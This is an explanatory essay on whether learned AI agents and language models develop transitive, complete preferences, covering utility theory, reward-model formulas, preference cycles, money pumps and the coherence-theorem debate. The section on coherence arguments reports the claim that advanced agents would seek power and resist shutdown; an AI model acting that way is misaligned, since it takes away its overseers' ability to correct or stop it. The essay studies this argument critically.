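# Whether Learned AI Agents Acquire Transitive Preferences and Other Rational-Choice Structure Without Being Designed to Have It

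## What would it mean for a trained agent to have transitive preferences?

Rational-choice theory, developed in economics and philosophy, describes an agent by its preferences among options and studies how those preferences should fit together. Its standard agent can rank all the options from best to worst, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Economists developed the theory to describe people and firms, and many of their familiar tools, such as the utility function and the indifference curve, are based on it. Artificial neural networks now make choices too. Some pick actions in a simulated world, and others answer questions such as which of two investments to buy. Designers do not usually write a ranking of the options into these systems. Their behaviour comes from training, so researchers need experiments to find out whether training produces anything like the orderly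 preferences the theory describes.

### Preferences, indifference and gaps

A preference is a comparison between options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee thinks tea is better, whether or not they like either drink. A preference relation collects all such comparisons over a set of options. The formal treatment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from the weak comparison "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers tea to coffee when it ranks tea at least as good as coffee but not coffee at least as good as tea. It is indifferent when it ranks each at least as good as the other.

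An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must also prefer tea to cocoa for their preferences to be transitive. If they prefer cocoa to tea instead, they have a preference cycle. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who can compare any two dishes on a menu, ties allowed, has complete preferences over that menu.

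People can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. For example, someone might be unable to choose between a job as a teacher and a job as a nurse, and still have no preference after the school adds $100 a year to its offer. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one of the options gets slightly better. By contrast, a shopper who is indifferent between two cans of soup will take the one with a coin taped to it. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in a preferential gap, because they think rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but doesn't require it to make one about every pair of options.

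Cycles are harder to defend, but a simple rule can produce one. Suppose a buyer compares each pair of cars on whichever feature stands out: A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and C and A on looks. The buyer may then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The philosopher John Broome replies to cases like this that the value of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison changes what the buyer is getting, the option's description should include that change, and the cycle disappears. Indifference can break transitivity too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste a difference of one grain, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

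### Why an orderly ranking can be written as numbers

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for options between which the agent is indifferent. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. When they are, each option's utility can be the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. For the drinker who prefers tea to coffee to cocoa, tea scores 3, coffee 2 and cocoa 1. If an agent prefers A to B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so A's count is higher. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, each is at least as good as everything the other is at least as good as, so their counts are equal. Completeness guarantees that these two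 cases cover every pair.

With a cycle the construction has nowhere to start. Write u for utility. Tea over coffee requires u(tea) > u(coffee), coffee over cocoa requires u(coffee) > u(cocoa), and cocoa over tea requires u(cocoa) > u(tea). Put together, these make u(tea) greater than itself. (A trader could also charge such a drinker a small fee for every swap around the cycle, which is the "money pump" argument for transitivity.)

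A gap causes a different problem. The person torn between teaching and nursing prefers the better-paid teaching job to the original one, so the function must give those two jobs different numbers. The number for nursing can't equal both, so the function will show a preference between nursing and at least one of the teaching jobs when the person has none.

The numbers in this kind of function record only order, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the drinker just as well as 100, 2 and −5. To measure how much better one option is than another, theorists use lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If this person is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 0.75. This calculation assumes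 that the person values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, which requires preferences to meet conditions beyond completeness and transitivity.

### Indifference curves

When options are bundles of two goods, an indifference curve is the set of bundles that an agent values equally. Suppose one apple is always worth two oranges to a shopper, and a bundle is written as (apples, oranges). Then (2,0), (1,2) and (0,4) are equally good, and they lie on a straight line when graphed. The function u = 2 × apples + oranges gives each of them a utility of 4. The shopper prefers the bundles on the line through (3,0), (2,2), (1,4) and (0,6), which all have a utility of 6.

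The slope of the line is −2, which means the shopper can trade one apple for two oranges and be no worse off. For most people, this rate of exchange depends on what they already have. Somebody with a crate of oranges and one apple will want more than two oranges for the apple, so the line bends. The same drawing works for risk and return, where the slope is the extra return an investor needs to accept a little more risk.

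Transitivity keeps these curves from crossing. Suppose the shopper were indifferent between (1,2) and (0,4), and also between (1,2) and (0,5). Transitivity would then make (0,4) and (0,5) equally good, even though (0,5) has one more orange.

Some agents have complete and transitive preferences but no indifference curves. One example is a shopper who always takes the bundle with more apples and looks at the oranges only to break a tie. No quantity of oranges makes up for losing even a piece of an apple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents such a "lexicographic" preference when goods come in continuous quantities. For a finite list of bundles, a utility function still exists, because each bundle can be scored by the number of others it beats.

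### Two kinds of learned agent

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what it computes. When researchers train a network by reward, the network receives a description of its situation and picks an action, and a program returns a number as the reward. For example, the network might choose between a left and a right bundle of fruit and receive two points per apple and one per orange. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. People choose the reward and the network's layout, called its architecture, but the training algorithm sets the weights. After training, the network keeps choosing without receiving rewards, and researchers have to examine its choices to find out whether they match the reward formula.

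A language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) describes how the model picks each token. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose a question asks for the answer A or B, and the logits are 2 for A and 1 for B. Among answers that name either letter, the model picks A about 73% of the time at temperature 1, about 88% at temperature 0.5, and almost always at temperatures near zero.

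A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often using human ratings of its answers. Developers may fit a separate "reward model" to those ratings, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, caution against mistaking the reward model for the language model's own values. A prompt can also change a model's preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, told a model to play an evil character and found that its ranking of tasks was weakly negatively correlated with its ranking as the default assistant. The agent being tested is therefore the network together with its prompt, and transitive preferences in one role do not establish transitive preferences in another.

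### Choices, representations and causes

Economists who work with revealed preference infer what an agent prefers from what it chooses, and on the strictest version a preference is just a disposition to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters for completeness. In a forced pairwise choice the agent must pick one option, so if choosing is preferring, completeness holds automatically. A network with a preferential gap still outputs A or B, so the gap shows only over many repetitions, if the answers stay split after the experimenter slightly improves one of the options.

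Saying that an agent has a single preference between two options also assumes that the preference doesn't depend on which other options are available. A customer who chooses tea over coffee, but switches to coffee when cocoa is also available, violates this assumption, which is called menu-independence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists it separately from transitivity in its account of a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley.

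Three claims about a network are easy to confuse. The weakest is that its choices fit a utility function, meaning that numbers can be assigned to the options so that, at least most of the time, it picks the option with the highest number. A stronger claim is that something inside the network represents this utility. The strongest is that this representation causes the choices.

Whether a utility function fits an agent depends only on the agent's behaviour. A three-line table reading "tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, tea over cocoa" fits a utility function perfectly, although it stores no utilities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses "preferences" in this behavioural sense, to mean that a model's behaviour looks as if preference orderings had generated it, without implying anything about the mechanism.

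Evidence of a representation has to come from the network's internal activity. Gilg and colleagues asked language models to choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted a utility for each task to the choices, and then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal activity, to predict those utilities. Because a probe might predict utilities by detecting a task's topic when topic correlates with utility, they also fitted the same kind of probe to a separate network that only encodes the content of text, and used it as a baseline to beat.

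A probe can accurately read a model's preferences from its internal activity even if the activity it reads doesn't cause the model's choices. Researchers usually test for causation by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the internal activity and checking whether behaviour changes, with a random direction of the same size as a control. Gilg and colleagues fitted probes in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, but claim causal control of pairwise choices only for Gemma. Activity that causes a model's answers to pairwise questions may not affect anything else the model does. This needs separate testing, as *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) points out in reviewing studies where models' actions did not match their stated values.

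### Where the structure could come from

A network's choices may be transitive because its architecture guarantees it. If a network scores each option separately, without any information about the alternative, and always chooses the option with the higher score, its choices cannot form a cycle, whatever its weights are. A language model has no such guarantee, because both options appear in the same prompt. Buchanan and Foster prove that within a single question, its logits behave exactly like utilities with random noise added. But a question about tea and coffee produces one set of logits and a question about coffee and cocoa produces another, and nothing in the design makes the two sets consistent. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat transitivity and the other axioms as restrictions to test.

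The structure can also come from the training signal. If a network earns two points per apple and one per orange, and always chooses the bundle with the higher reward, it ranks bundles by 2 × apples + oranges, apart from ties. Its choices are transitive because the designers supplied that ranking through the reward. A training signal can also contain a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each rater's preferences are transitive, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A network trained to follow the majority would learn these cyclic preferences.

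A network can also acquire structure that neither its architecture nor its training signal requires. Suppose a network is rewarded for choosing tea over coffee and coffee over cocoa, but is never offered tea and cocoa together in training, so its reward doesn't depend on how it would choose between them. If its architecture allows either choice and it still picks tea over cocoa, it has extended the order to a pair it wasn't trained on.

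In language models, it is hard to distinguish inherited structure from acquired structure. Learning to predict text doesn't require a model to answer preference questions consistently, but people wrote the text, and it reflects their rankings. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models may develop utilities that neither purely mirror the training data nor follow simple rewards. Chawla and colleagues expect the same training to produce less unified preferences, because millions of authors with incompatible values wrote the text and post-training pools raters who may judge by different standards. On their account, a model could contain only transitive orderings and still cycle, as the three raters do.

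## Which designs guarantee transitivity, and which leave it open?

### Separate scores and joint comparisons

A network cannot have a preference cycle if it scores each option separately and picks the one with the highest score. If it picks A over B and B over C, then A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, so A also scores higher than C. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) describes a method that does the same with a language model, asking it to rate one option at a time and then ranking the options by their ratings.

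Transitivity is not guaranteed when an option's score depends on the other options available. Suppose a network compares two laptops by giving each a point for every feature on which it rates higher. Laptop A rates 3 for battery, 1 for screen and 2 for keyboard. Laptop B rates 2, 3 and 1 on the same features, and laptop C rates 1, 2 and 3. A beats B on battery and keyboard, B beats C on battery and screen, and C beats A on screen and keyboard. The network always picks the laptop with more points, but A gets two points against B and only one against C, so the choices form a cycle.

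A network that reads both options together can learn a rule like this. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses models that read two responses to a prompt as one piece of text and output which is better. These models can represent cycles, but their output also depends on which response comes first, even when developers shuffle the order during training. A network that reads both options still can't represent a cycle if it only takes a weighted sum of the left option's features and subtracts the same weighted sum for the right option, because it is then comparing two separate scores.

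A language model's logits always rank the possible answers to one question, but the model computes new logits for each question, so its answers to separate questions can form a cycle. To avoid this, an experimenter could ask for a ranking of all the options in one answer. That ranking may change when the prompt lists the options in a different order, and models can fail to produce a valid ranking of a long list. When Karnysheva and colleagues asked three models from 2023 to rank 40 objects in each of 23 situations, GPT-4 produced a valid ranking in seven, Gemini in two and Llama 2 in none.

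### What a network inherits from its reward

A network whose architecture allows cyclic preferences will still have transitive ones if its reward ranks the options and it learns that reward perfectly. Suppose each option has a different fixed reward, the network receives the reward of whichever option it picks, and it trains on every pair until it always picks the option with the higher reward. If it picks A over B and B over C, then A's reward is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's. A's reward is therefore higher than C's, so the network picks A over C.

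The one exception is a tie, where options earn equal reward. With two points per apple and one per orange, the bundles (2,0), (1,2) and (0,4) all earn 4 points, so a network could choose among them in a cycle without losing reward. It would lose reward in a cycle that included options with different rewards, because it would have to choose a lower-reward option over a higher-reward one at least once.

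Transitive choices in a network like this are evidence only that training worked. Whether transitivity emerges is an open question only when one of the argument's assumptions fails.

Training may leave out some pairs. Ten options form 45 pairs, so if a network is trained only on the nine pairs that are adjacent in the ranking, its reward doesn't determine its choice on the other 36.

Learning may also be imperfect, but not all mistakes lead to cycles. A network that has wrongly learned to value bundles at 3 × apples + oranges will sometimes pick the wrong bundle, but its choices are still transitive. Random mistakes on individual pairs can cause cycles. With three options and an independent error rate of e on each pair, the chance of a cycle is e(1 − e), or about 5% when e is 5%.

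The reward may change with the context. An agent might earn more from water than food when it is thirsty, and more from food when it is hungry. Its choices can be transitive in every context and still look cyclic if an experimenter tests each pair of options in a different context. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that reinforcement learning assumes a fixed numerical reward for each situation and action, while human preferences constantly drift.

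Finally, the training signal may contain no ranking for the network to learn. If a program rewards a network for picking rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock, the network gets the most reward by choosing in a cycle. Human judgements can also produce a cyclic signal.

### Reward models fitted to human comparisons

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect comparisons. Raters look at two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to assign each response a number that fits these picks, and further training makes the language model more likely to write responses with high numbers. The usual link between the numbers and the picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

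P(y beats y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y')), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(y) is the reward of response y. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A response wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The model predicts that y wins more than half the time exactly when r(y) is higher than r(y'), so its predictions cannot cycle. It also requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

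Now take the three raters from the previous section, whose majority cycles although each rater's own preferences are transitive. This is known as the Condorcet paradox. Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these figures, a Bradley-Terry model needs

r(A) − r(B) = r(B) − r(C) = r(C) − r(A) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The three differences always add up to zero, but they would have to add up to about 2.08, so no set of rewards can fit all three preferences. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If the raters never compare A with C, the fit looks perfect. It puts A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C, and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although two of the three raters prefer C.

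Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on four datasets they had built to contain cycles, and the models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the preferences correctly. A Bradley-Terry model ranks the options, so it can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, which is 67% if each pair appears equally often. The three models that scored about 62% were therefore close to the best a ranking can do, although Zhang and colleagues liken the results to random guessing in their abstract.

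Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that the response most raters prefer gets the higher reward, and put no condition on the probabilities. They prove that, if no pair of responses splits the raters evenly, such a reward exists if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. As before, a cycle rules out such a reward because scores cannot form a cycle. Without ties or cycles, the majority's preferences over a finite set of responses form a ranking, and a reward can assign higher numbers to higher-ranked responses. They also show that any longer cycle includes three responses that themselves form a cycle, so checking every triple is enough.

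How often majority preferences form a cycle depends on how the raters' opinions vary. With three responses there are six possible rankings, and when Liu and colleagues drew the share of raters holding each ranking at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that, with any number of raters from three up, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that raters' rankings are independent and that the responses' underlying appeal stays within fixed limits, so a long list has to contain many responses of similar appeal. Majority preferences over a long list can also contain a cycle and still be transitive nearly everywhere.

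A reward model is guaranteed to rank responses transitively only when they answer the same prompt, because the reward depends on the prompt as well as the response. For example, a Bradley-Terry model may give the higher reward to "tea" for the question "tea or coffee?", to "coffee" for "coffee or cocoa?", and to "cocoa" for "cocoa or tea?". The rewards for each question contain no cycle, but an assistant trained to the optimum on all three would prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Fitting the reward with a transitive formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant will have transitive preferences.

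### Models that allow cycles

General preference models describe a response with several numbers instead of one. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, the network reads each response separately and gives it a vector. In the simplest case the vector has two coordinates, x and y, and the score of response i against response j is

s(i, j) = x_i y_j − y_i x_j

The probability that i beats j is sigmoid(s(i, j)). Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so a response's probability of winning doesn't depend on whether it comes first. For longer vectors, the score is the sum of one term of this form for each pair of coordinates.

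Three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees produce a cycle. Let A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Then:

- s(A, B) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- s(B, C) = (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- s(C, A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Each response beats the next about 70% of the time. The model also learns a scale for each prompt, and multiplying the scores by 0.8 lowers this to the two-thirds in the Condorcet example. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), which makes the score r_i − r_j. So reading each option separately doesn't guarantee transitivity if the network describes each option with more than one number. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough coordinates, their model can represent any skew-symmetric table of scores, cyclic or not, and it reached 100% accuracy on all four of their cyclic datasets.

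*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states at one point that these models represent cycles in more than two dimensions, but the example above needs only two. The paper's theorem is about a harder case, a cycle together with a fourth response that beats every member of it, which does need more than two coordinates. The vectors A, B and C add up to zero, so the scores of any fourth response D against them also add up to zero and can't all be positive. Four coordinates are enough, because appending (1, 0) to each of A, B and C leaves the scores among them unchanged, and D = (0, 0, 0, −1) then scores 1 against each. The theorem also states that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle for which no response beats every member. But the proof chooses the cycle's vectors in advance, and with four or more coordinates a model could get the same scores from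 different vectors that do allow such a response.

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding an ordinary reward to the score:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic score of i against j

They draw on a result from game theory that any skew-symmetric score splits in exactly one way into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part is the difference between two options' average scores against the whole set, and the cyclic part is the remainder. Suppose A scores 3 against B, B scores 3 against C, and A scores 3 against C. Counting a zero for each option against itself, the averages are 2, 0 and −2. The transitive part is therefore 2 for A against B, 2 for B against C, and 4 for A against C, which leaves remainders of 1, 1 and −1. These remainders form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), even though the preferences themselves are transitive. A cyclic part in a fitted model is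 therefore not evidence of a preference cycle.

The two parts also separate cleanly only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the cyclic part may include some of the ranking.

Allowing cycles helps only a little on ordinary preference data. RewardBench 2 tests how well reward models pick good responses from several candidates. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the combined model scored 70.95%, Bradley-Terry 70.10%, and the best general preference model 70.08%. With the smaller Gemma-2B, the scores were 57.63%, 55.93% and 56.40%, respectively. A single ranking seems to capture most of what this benchmark measures.

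If preferences do cycle, there may be no response that beats all the others. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, handles this by training two language models against each other, each to write responses that raters would prefer to the other's. In the Condorcet example, the solution is to write each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair ties, the solution is a single response exactly when one response beats all the others. If a fourth response beat A, B and C, the solution would be to always write that response, even though the other three would still form a cycle.

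### Imposing an order from outside

A developer who needs orderly choices from a language model can process the model's answers without changing the model. Karnysheva and colleagues ask a model about every pair of options in both orders, and treat two options as equally good if the answers conflict. One of their methods, Pairwise-Score, gives an option one point for each option it beats and half a point for each tie, and chooses the option with the most points. Another, Pairwise-SCC, treats all the options in a cycle as equally good.

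Suppose a model's answers fit the ranking A, B, C, D except that it prefers D to A. Pairwise-Score gives A and B two points each and C and D one each, so A and B tie for first place. Pairwise-SCC finds that the four options form a cycle and ranks them all equally. Both results are transitive, but these methods would produce a transitive ranking even if the answers came from coin flips, so their rankings can't be used to test whether the model's own preferences are transitive.

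The points also depend on which options are on the list. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each option has one point. Adding an option D that loses to A but beats B and C moves A ahead of C, even though the model still prefers C to A. The choices stay consistent only if the developer fixes the list and computes the points once.

Karnysheva and colleagues compared the results with the preferences of a model user, a set of judgements about which of the 40 objects matter in each situation. With GPT-4, Pairwise-Score matched 85% of this user's strict preferences, compared with 80% for the raw pairwise answers. With Llama 2, the figures were 68% and 21%. Pooling many comparisons probably cancels some of the language model's errors. Pairwise-SCC matched only 14% with GPT-4, because it merged the 40 objects into about two groups.

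Pairwise-SCC did best on a second measure, which also penalises strict preferences that the user doesn't have. The penalty is a full point for reversing a preference but only half a point for missing one, which favours a method that ranks most objects as equal. With Llama 2, Pairwise-SCC put all 40 objects in a single group in nearly every situation and still beat Pairwise-Score.

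## Does the pressure to perform well push a learner towards consistent preferences?

### The money pump

An agent with a preference cycle can lose money by making trades it likes. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will always pay $1 to swap a drink for one they prefer. They start with a cup of cocoa and $10. A trader gives them coffee for the cocoa and $1, then tea for the coffee and $1, then cocoa for the tea and $1. Each trade gets them a drink they prefer, but they end up with a cup of cocoa and $7. The trader can repeat these trades until the money runs out.

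This money pump works only if all three swaps are available. As the essay *a confusion about preference orderings* points out, an agent can prefer one state to another without being able to move directly between them. If nobody sells cocoa for tea, the drinker pays $2 for two upgrades and stops.

The pump also works only if the drinker doesn't look ahead. Suppose they know that exactly these three offers will come, in this order. They can work out that if they buy the tea, they will then pay to swap it for cocoa and end up with cocoa and $7. They would rather keep the coffee and $9, so they accept the first trade and refuse the second, and end up with a drink they prefer to the one they started with. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit agents who know every trade in advance.

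Transitivity can fail without a cycle, and these failures are harder to exploit. Suppose the drinker prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, but is indifferent between tea and cocoa. Starting with cocoa, they pay $1 to switch to coffee and $1 to switch to tea, then trade the tea for cocoa if the trader adds $1. They now have cocoa again and $1 less. If they have a preferential gap between tea and cocoa, the extra $1 may not persuade them to give up the tea. The trader could instead begin by offering them a free choice between tea and cocoa. If they pick cocoa, they will pay $2 to switch to coffee and then tea, although they could have had the tea for free. But a drinker who foresees this will pick the tea at the start.

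### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

Researchers in AI safety have built a much stronger claim on examples like these. Elliott Thornley sets out their argument, and rejects it, in *There are no coherence theorems*. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Proponents claim that "coherence theorems" show that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they act as if they maximise expected utility. They also claim that sufficiently advanced AI agents won't pursue dominated strategies, and conclude that these agents will act like expected-utility maximisers. They often add that such agents are likely to seek power and resist shutdown.

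Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. One theorem that people cite is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires someone who prefers tea to coffee to also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. Continuity requires someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam to prefer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam over Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is high enough, and to prefer Bangkok when that chance is low enough. The theorem is not about losing money or dominated strategies. Money pumps are meant to connect the conditions to these, but they rely on assumptions about the agent and the trades, which may be false.

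The Complete Class Theorem does deal with dominated strategies. Suppose someone has to decide what to take on a walk, and the outcomes have these utilities:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Good umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Leaky umbrella | 5 | 6 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 |

The good umbrella dominates the leaky one because it is better in the rain and no worse otherwise. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a positive chance. Taking the good umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 40%, taking no umbrella is best if it is below 40%, and taking the leaky umbrella is never best.

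But the table already contains utilities, and nobody could fill it in for an agent whose preferences over the outcomes were cyclic or had gaps. The proof depends on these utilities because it treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each circumstance. It then finds a line (or a plane, with more circumstances) that separates the available policies from the points that would dominate the chosen one, and the slope of the line gives the probabilities. The theorem therefore assumes completeness and transitivity, so it can't show that an agent needs them to avoid dominated strategies.

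The theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many circumstances. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game with infinitely many numbers to pick from, in which refusing to play is undominated but never maximises expected utility. For example, suppose the player wins unless the number they pick comes up. Every pick loses in one circumstance, so no pick dominates refusing. But whatever probabilities the player assigns, some number is unlikely enough that betting against it has higher expected utility than refusing.

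One of Thornley's critics replied that money pumps can justify the assumptions of the Complete Class Theorem. The three-drink pump would establish transitivity, another pump would establish completeness, and the theorem would supply the rest of the argument. The pump for completeness works on someone like the person torn between teaching and nursing. They have an offer of a teaching job with a $100 bonus, and they have no preference between nursing and teaching, with or without the bonus. They might swap the offer for a nursing job, then swap that for the same teaching job without the bonus, which is strictly worse than the offer they started with.

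Thornley answers that they don't have to make both swaps. They could follow a policy of never choosing an option that they like less than one they have already turned down. After giving up the teaching job with the bonus, they would refuse the one without it. They would be no worse off by their own standards, because they have no preference between nursing and the teaching job without the bonus. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, and never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

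Critics object that this replaces one assumption about preferences with several about knowledge and policy. They also doubt that an agent with a single gap would behave very differently from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley accepts both points, but replies that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently. Another objection is that his definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow, to which he replies that he took it from the people who made the argument.

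The policy doesn't help an agent whose preferences form a cycle. Suppose the drinker has traded cocoa for coffee and then coffee for tea. The policy forbids them to keep the tea, because they have turned down cocoa, which they prefer to tea. It also forbids them to switch back to cocoa, because they have turned down coffee, which they prefer to cocoa. Money pumps are therefore a better argument against cycles than against gaps.

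### Committees with vetoes

Incomplete preferences can arise when several agents decide together. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* models an agent with preferential gaps as a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto a trade. Its main example is a financial market, where a trade happens only if both sides want it.

Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, use an example in which they have to share a pizza. Their utilities for the toppings are:

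| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both of them prefer the new one. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. As a committee, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. As with the teaching and nursing jobs, no utility function can represent these preferences. But the committee's preferences contain no cycles, because any swap it accepts raises both members' utilities.

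Wentworth originally thought that a committee like this had no reason to change. In the later essay, he and Lorell argue that it can do better by its members' own standards if they make a contract. Suppose David and John have a 10% chance of having a mushroom pizza and being offered anchovy, and a 90% chance of having an anchovy pizza and being offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, David's expected utility is 2.8 and John's is 1.1. If both give up their vetoes, David's falls to 2.1 because he usually loses his anchovy pizza.

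They can fix this by drawing lots. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and with probability 1/9 David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The chance of ending up with anchovy is still 90%, but the other 10% is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected utility rises to 2.9 and John's to 1.2. If the draw removes David's veto, the committee has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Otherwise it prefers both pepperoni and anchovy to mushroom but has no preference between the two, which a utility function can represent as a tie.

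Wentworth and Lorell claim that any committee whose preferences don't fit a utility function can gain from a contract of this kind, so only committees that act like a single utility maximiser are stable. They present this as an intuitive argument and acknowledge several gaps in it. For example, the members must agree about which offers are likely, and must think ahead when they make the contract but not when they trade.

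Thornley responds that an agent that thinks ahead when it trades doesn't need the contract. If it knows it can swap anchovy for pepperoni later, it can accept anchovy now. Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery and still avoid dominated strategies.

He also argues that a fixed preference doesn't always help an agent that can't think ahead. Suppose it has a gap between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In one, it can get an improved version of A only by choosing B first, and in the other, an improved version of B only by choosing A first. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing the improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. The contract in the pizza example works because the pair know roughly how often each offer will come.

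### Does an inconsistent agent have a reason to change?

A drinker who has lost $3 to a money pump might decide to get rid of the cycle in their preferences, since they would rather have cocoa and $10 than cocoa and $7. But the researcher Katja Grace points out that they also preferred the result of each trade to what they had before it. She doesn't see why they should change because of the loss and ignore the three improvements.

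She develops the point with indifference curves. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Two indifference lines with different slopes then run through every bundle. If the agent has two apples, it can move along one line to $4, and then along the other from $4 to four apples. It is indifferent at each step, so two apples seem to be worth the same as four. By combining the two lines, it can reach any other bundle of apples and dollars. The inconsistency also extends to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth both one apple and two.

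Grace concludes that an agent like this is implicitly indifferent between everything. It can count making its preferences more consistent as an improvement, but it can equally count making them less consistent as one. She isn't sure that every inconsistency has this effect, and notes that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything. People seem to her to become more consistent over time, and she asks why.

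Her argument chains indifferences together, so it assumes that indifference is transitive. An agent that violates transitivity might accept every swap but still prefer four apples to two when it compares them directly. It would then have a reason of its own to object to swaps that took it from four apples to two. But that reason wouldn't determine which preference it should give up. The drinker, for example, could escape the money pump by dropping any one of three preferences.

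### When training removes a cycle

Training can remove a cycle from a network's preferences even if the network has no reason to want it removed. The training algorithm changes the weights according to the reward, whether or not the network can recognise a loss or would object to one. *Crystal Healing* makes a related distinction between coherence theorems, which describe ideal agents, and selection theorems, which describe the kinds of agents that different training regimes produce.

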